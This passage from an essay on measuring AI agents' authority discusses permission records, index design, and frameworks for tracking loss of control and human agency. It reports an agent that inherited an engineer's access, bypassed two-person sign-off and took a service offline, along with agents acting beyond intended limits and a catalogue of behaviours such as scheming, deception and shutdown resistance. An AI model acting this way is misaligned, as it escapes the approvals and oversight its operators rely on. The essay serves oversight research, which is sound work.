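The third section lists consequential actions. For each one, it gives how reversible the action is, the required checkpoint and the person or role that approves it. The organisation can also set spending caps, so one document could cover access, supervision, reversibility and resources. The change log would show when each changed.

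The profile isn't designed to be combined across organisations, however. It stays inside the organisation, and each organisation decides how much detail to include. If one company writes that payments are "conditional" and another gives a limit of $10,000, a regulator can't combine the two. A short form with a few compulsory fields, including the name of the model, would be more useful for national statistics, though the World Economic Forum suggests that common profiles could eventually connect to registries.

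Published catalogues don't fill the gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes agents that researchers can access and that meet tests of autonomy, impact and developer significance. It would normally leave out a payments agent that a bank built for itself. Internal use at AI companies is even harder to observe, because the company is both the model provider and the employer and so holds all the records. The largest incident in Bouke's collection involved agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation, and no customer's register would have listed them.

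State laws may reveal some of this. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York will too from January 2027. But these laws cover large developers and serious incidents, so they won't reveal much about ordinary companies' agents.

Reports also tend to omit information an index would need. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. Neither database records how autonomous the system was, whether there was a checkpoint, how many actions followed the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. For nine of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, the reports don't show whether the agent could have completed its task without leaving its permitted scope.

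### Documented and actual authority

Even complete permission records would describe what companies have written down, which may differ from what happens. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) illustrates this with an invented consumer goods company where a regional director must approve any discount above 10%. A new director has taken over, but sales staff still ask the previous one, whom they trust, and the software still lists that person as the approver. Staff often agree urgent discounts by phone and log the approval later. Sales and Finance also calculate the percentage differently, so they can disagree about whether a discount needs approval. A company that gave an agent the permissions in its software would be copying an arrangement that matches neither its policy nor what its staff do.

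Shariff proposes measuring the gap between documents and practice in three ways: comparing the recorded approver with whoever actually made the decision, mapping who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff. The method would combine the results into a score that is zero when documents and practice agree. A separate check would examine who sets an agent's goals and limits. Shariff has not yet run the planned pilot. Comparing approvals is the most practical place to start, because mapping staff communications would raise serious privacy problems.

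The evidence that agents' settings can mislead is firmer. Chen and colleagues found that the planning mode of OpenCode, a coding agent, restricts its ordinary file-editing tool but still lets it run commands that edit files, so it can bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode. Gemini's planning mode removes the ability to run commands, and the number of outcomes falls from 552 to 76. A register that recorded both agents as "planning only" would greatly understate what OpenCode can do.

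Approvals can fail in a similar way. In December 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let the agent bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and take a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Anyone relying on the company's rules would have assumed that two people approved any such change.

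A regulator could test a random sample of agents to estimate how far their actual spending power differs from what companies report. Suppose companies report that their agents can spend $100 million a day, and tests of 200 agents show that they can spend 1.4 times what their records state. The corrected total would be $140 million a day. This estimate would be rough, because one agent with unexpected access to a large account could change it a lot.

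### Comparing one year with the next

A figure that people follow over time also has to stay comparable when its definition changes. Suppose a regulator publishes an average score for payments agents, with equal weights for access and resources. In the first year the averages are 0.4 for access and 0.2 for resources, which gives a score of 0.30. In the second year the resources average rises to 0.3, which gives 0.35. But if the regulator has meanwhile raised the weight on resources to 70%, the second year's score is 0.33, and the published increase is 0.03 instead of 0.05.

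Fixed weights avoid this but go out of date. A better method is to recalculate the earlier year's score whenever the weights change. With the new weights, the first year's score would have been 0.26, so the increase is 27%. Statisticians can apply that percentage to the old series, which preserves the trend without keeping the old weights.

New kinds of tool cause a similar problem, because a fixed list of tools will miss whatever developers invent next. A list of outcomes should last longer, since deleting a customer's records is the same outcome whether the agent uses a browser or a tool that doesn't exist yet. But the list of outcomes will need updating too, and that can change scores. Gemini's normal mode can bring about 552 of the 599 outcomes, or 92%. If Chen and colleagues added 100 outcomes that it couldn't bring about, its score would fall to 79% without any loss of authority. Whoever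 maintains the list should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one period.

A better model is the hardest change to handle because it can do more with the same permissions, as the British government's test on a simulated company network showed. Shajari notes that an agent can also change through a new prompt, a stored memory or a learned skill. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a single model release can transform the risks an insurer has taken on, even if the model has no flaw.

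A single series can't properly show both the authority agents have been granted and the authority they could attain. A regulator could publish the two side by side, taking granted authority from permission records and estimating attainable authority by retesting agents after each major release. If companies replaced their models but left permissions unchanged, granted authority would stay flat while attainable authority might jump.

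### Splitting agents and adding approvals

Once a score has consequences, companies will look for easy ways to lower it, as banks do at the end of the year. For example, they could split an agent into several with smaller limits. Treating cooperating agents as one system closes this loophole only if somebody checks which agents cooperate, so it would be safer to add up everything one company's agents can do, as bank regulators do with a group's subsidiaries.

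Adding approvals that nobody takes seriously is harder to prevent. In *AuthorityLens*, the main agent scores 0.916 in Gemini's most permissive mode. Adding an AI reviewer lowers the score to 0.468, because the agent then needs the reviewer for almost every outcome. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer regardless of how carefully it works, so a company could lower its score just as much by adding a reviewer that approved everything.

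An index that counts only human review has the same weakness when the reviewers are inattentive. Giving credit only for the errors that reviewers catch in tests would help if the regulator or an outside auditor chose the test cases, because a company could plant errors that are easy to spot.

### Checking the index against incidents

A company could test the published scores by recording a year's incidents and losses, and a regulator could validate an index the same way across several thousand deployments. If an agent's daily spending limit alone predicts losses as well as the full index does, the other components aren't worth including.

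An authority index should predict the size of incidents better than their frequency, because it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to misbehave. The index should also predict frequency to some extent, since agents that act more often have more chances to go wrong. But an index that predicted size well and frequency poorly could still be measuring authority correctly.

Existing incident records can't settle this, although they seem at first to support it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of agent failures and security flaws. Among the 336 in which a generative AI system acted, the share with real harm was 8% for both assistants and agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

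Most of this pattern may come from how the cases became public. Researchers often report flaws before anyone is hurt, and 92% of the records for assistants came from such reports or from research demonstrations, compared with 44% for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full collection the same mix of sources, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. Some of those figures rest on only one or two cases. The registry also doesn't count agents that ran without incident or record tool access for any case, and it has too little information on authority, reversibility or financial losses to analyse.

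A proper test of whether the index predicts incidents would need a large sample. If each deployment has a 1% chance of an incident in a year, 1,000 deployments would produce about ten. Even if seven of those occurred in the higher-scoring half, a result at least that good would happen by chance about 17% of the time. With 10,000 deployments and 70 of 100 incidents in the higher-scoring half, the chance would be below one in 10,000. Testing whether the index predicts the size of losses would take longer, because a few very large losses may make up most of the total. Data on near misses would help if companies agreed to report them.

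Using the index could also make it look less accurate. If companies respond to high scores by supervising those agents more closely, the agents will cause fewer incidents, and the scores will seem wrong. The fairest test would therefore take place before anyone acts on the scores.

### Warning levels

Some researchers would track what AI systems do instead of what they are in a position to do. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They watch for seven kinds of behaviour:

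- scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate)
- manipulation
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

The evidence determines a warning level:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No such behaviour observed |
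| 1 | Observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more behaviours in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail and harm occurs on a large scale |

This avoids weights, is easy to explain to a minister, and can use evidence from incidents that have no common unit. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues join many of the conditions with "and/or", so analysts could disagree about the level. The intrusions of 2026 mostly began in tests, which suggests a low level. Yet the agents reached real companies' systems and operated outside their intended limits, which is one of the conditions for Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level,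 but they say the seven behaviours have appeared in real use as well as in research, which would rule out Levels 0 and 1.

The levels also depend on misbehaviour rather than authority, so the level wouldn't change if every company doubled its agents' spending limits and nothing went wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. An authority index could rise earlier, while permissions were still fairly easy to reduce.

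### Whose agreement a decision needs

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) approach the problem through group decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND. They call a group a decisive coalition if its members can settle an outcome together, and a minimal one if losing any single member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

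Suppose a loan committee of three people decides by majority. Any two members form a minimal coalition, so there are three such coalitions, all entirely human. If an AI system replaces one person, two of the three coalitions include the system, but none can decide without a human. If a second system replaces another person, the two systems can approve a loan alone. If both run on the same model and always vote alike, the remaining person can never change the result.

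Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That description would also fit a company whose founder makes every decision, so the coalition's membership matters as much as its size. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider setting a minimum number of human participants for high-stakes decisions, such as military ones, and check whether people could take decisions back.

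Unlike spending limits and permissions, the model captures whether people still have a say. It would be difficult to apply to a whole economy, because somebody would have to list the decisions and work out the real rules for each. Counting coalitions also gives a decision about office furniture the same importance as one about a hospital, unless somebody adds weights.

AI can also gain influence without a vote. If a system shortlists three loan applications out of a hundred and three people choose among them, every coalition in the final vote is human. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. An auditor could detect it by treating the shortlisting as a separate decision that the system makes alone.

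In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to do this. The override rate seems especially important, because a person who approves every recommendation still counts as a member of the coalition. But a low rate could mean either that people have stopped checking or that the recommendations are good, and auditors would again need to plant errors to tell which.
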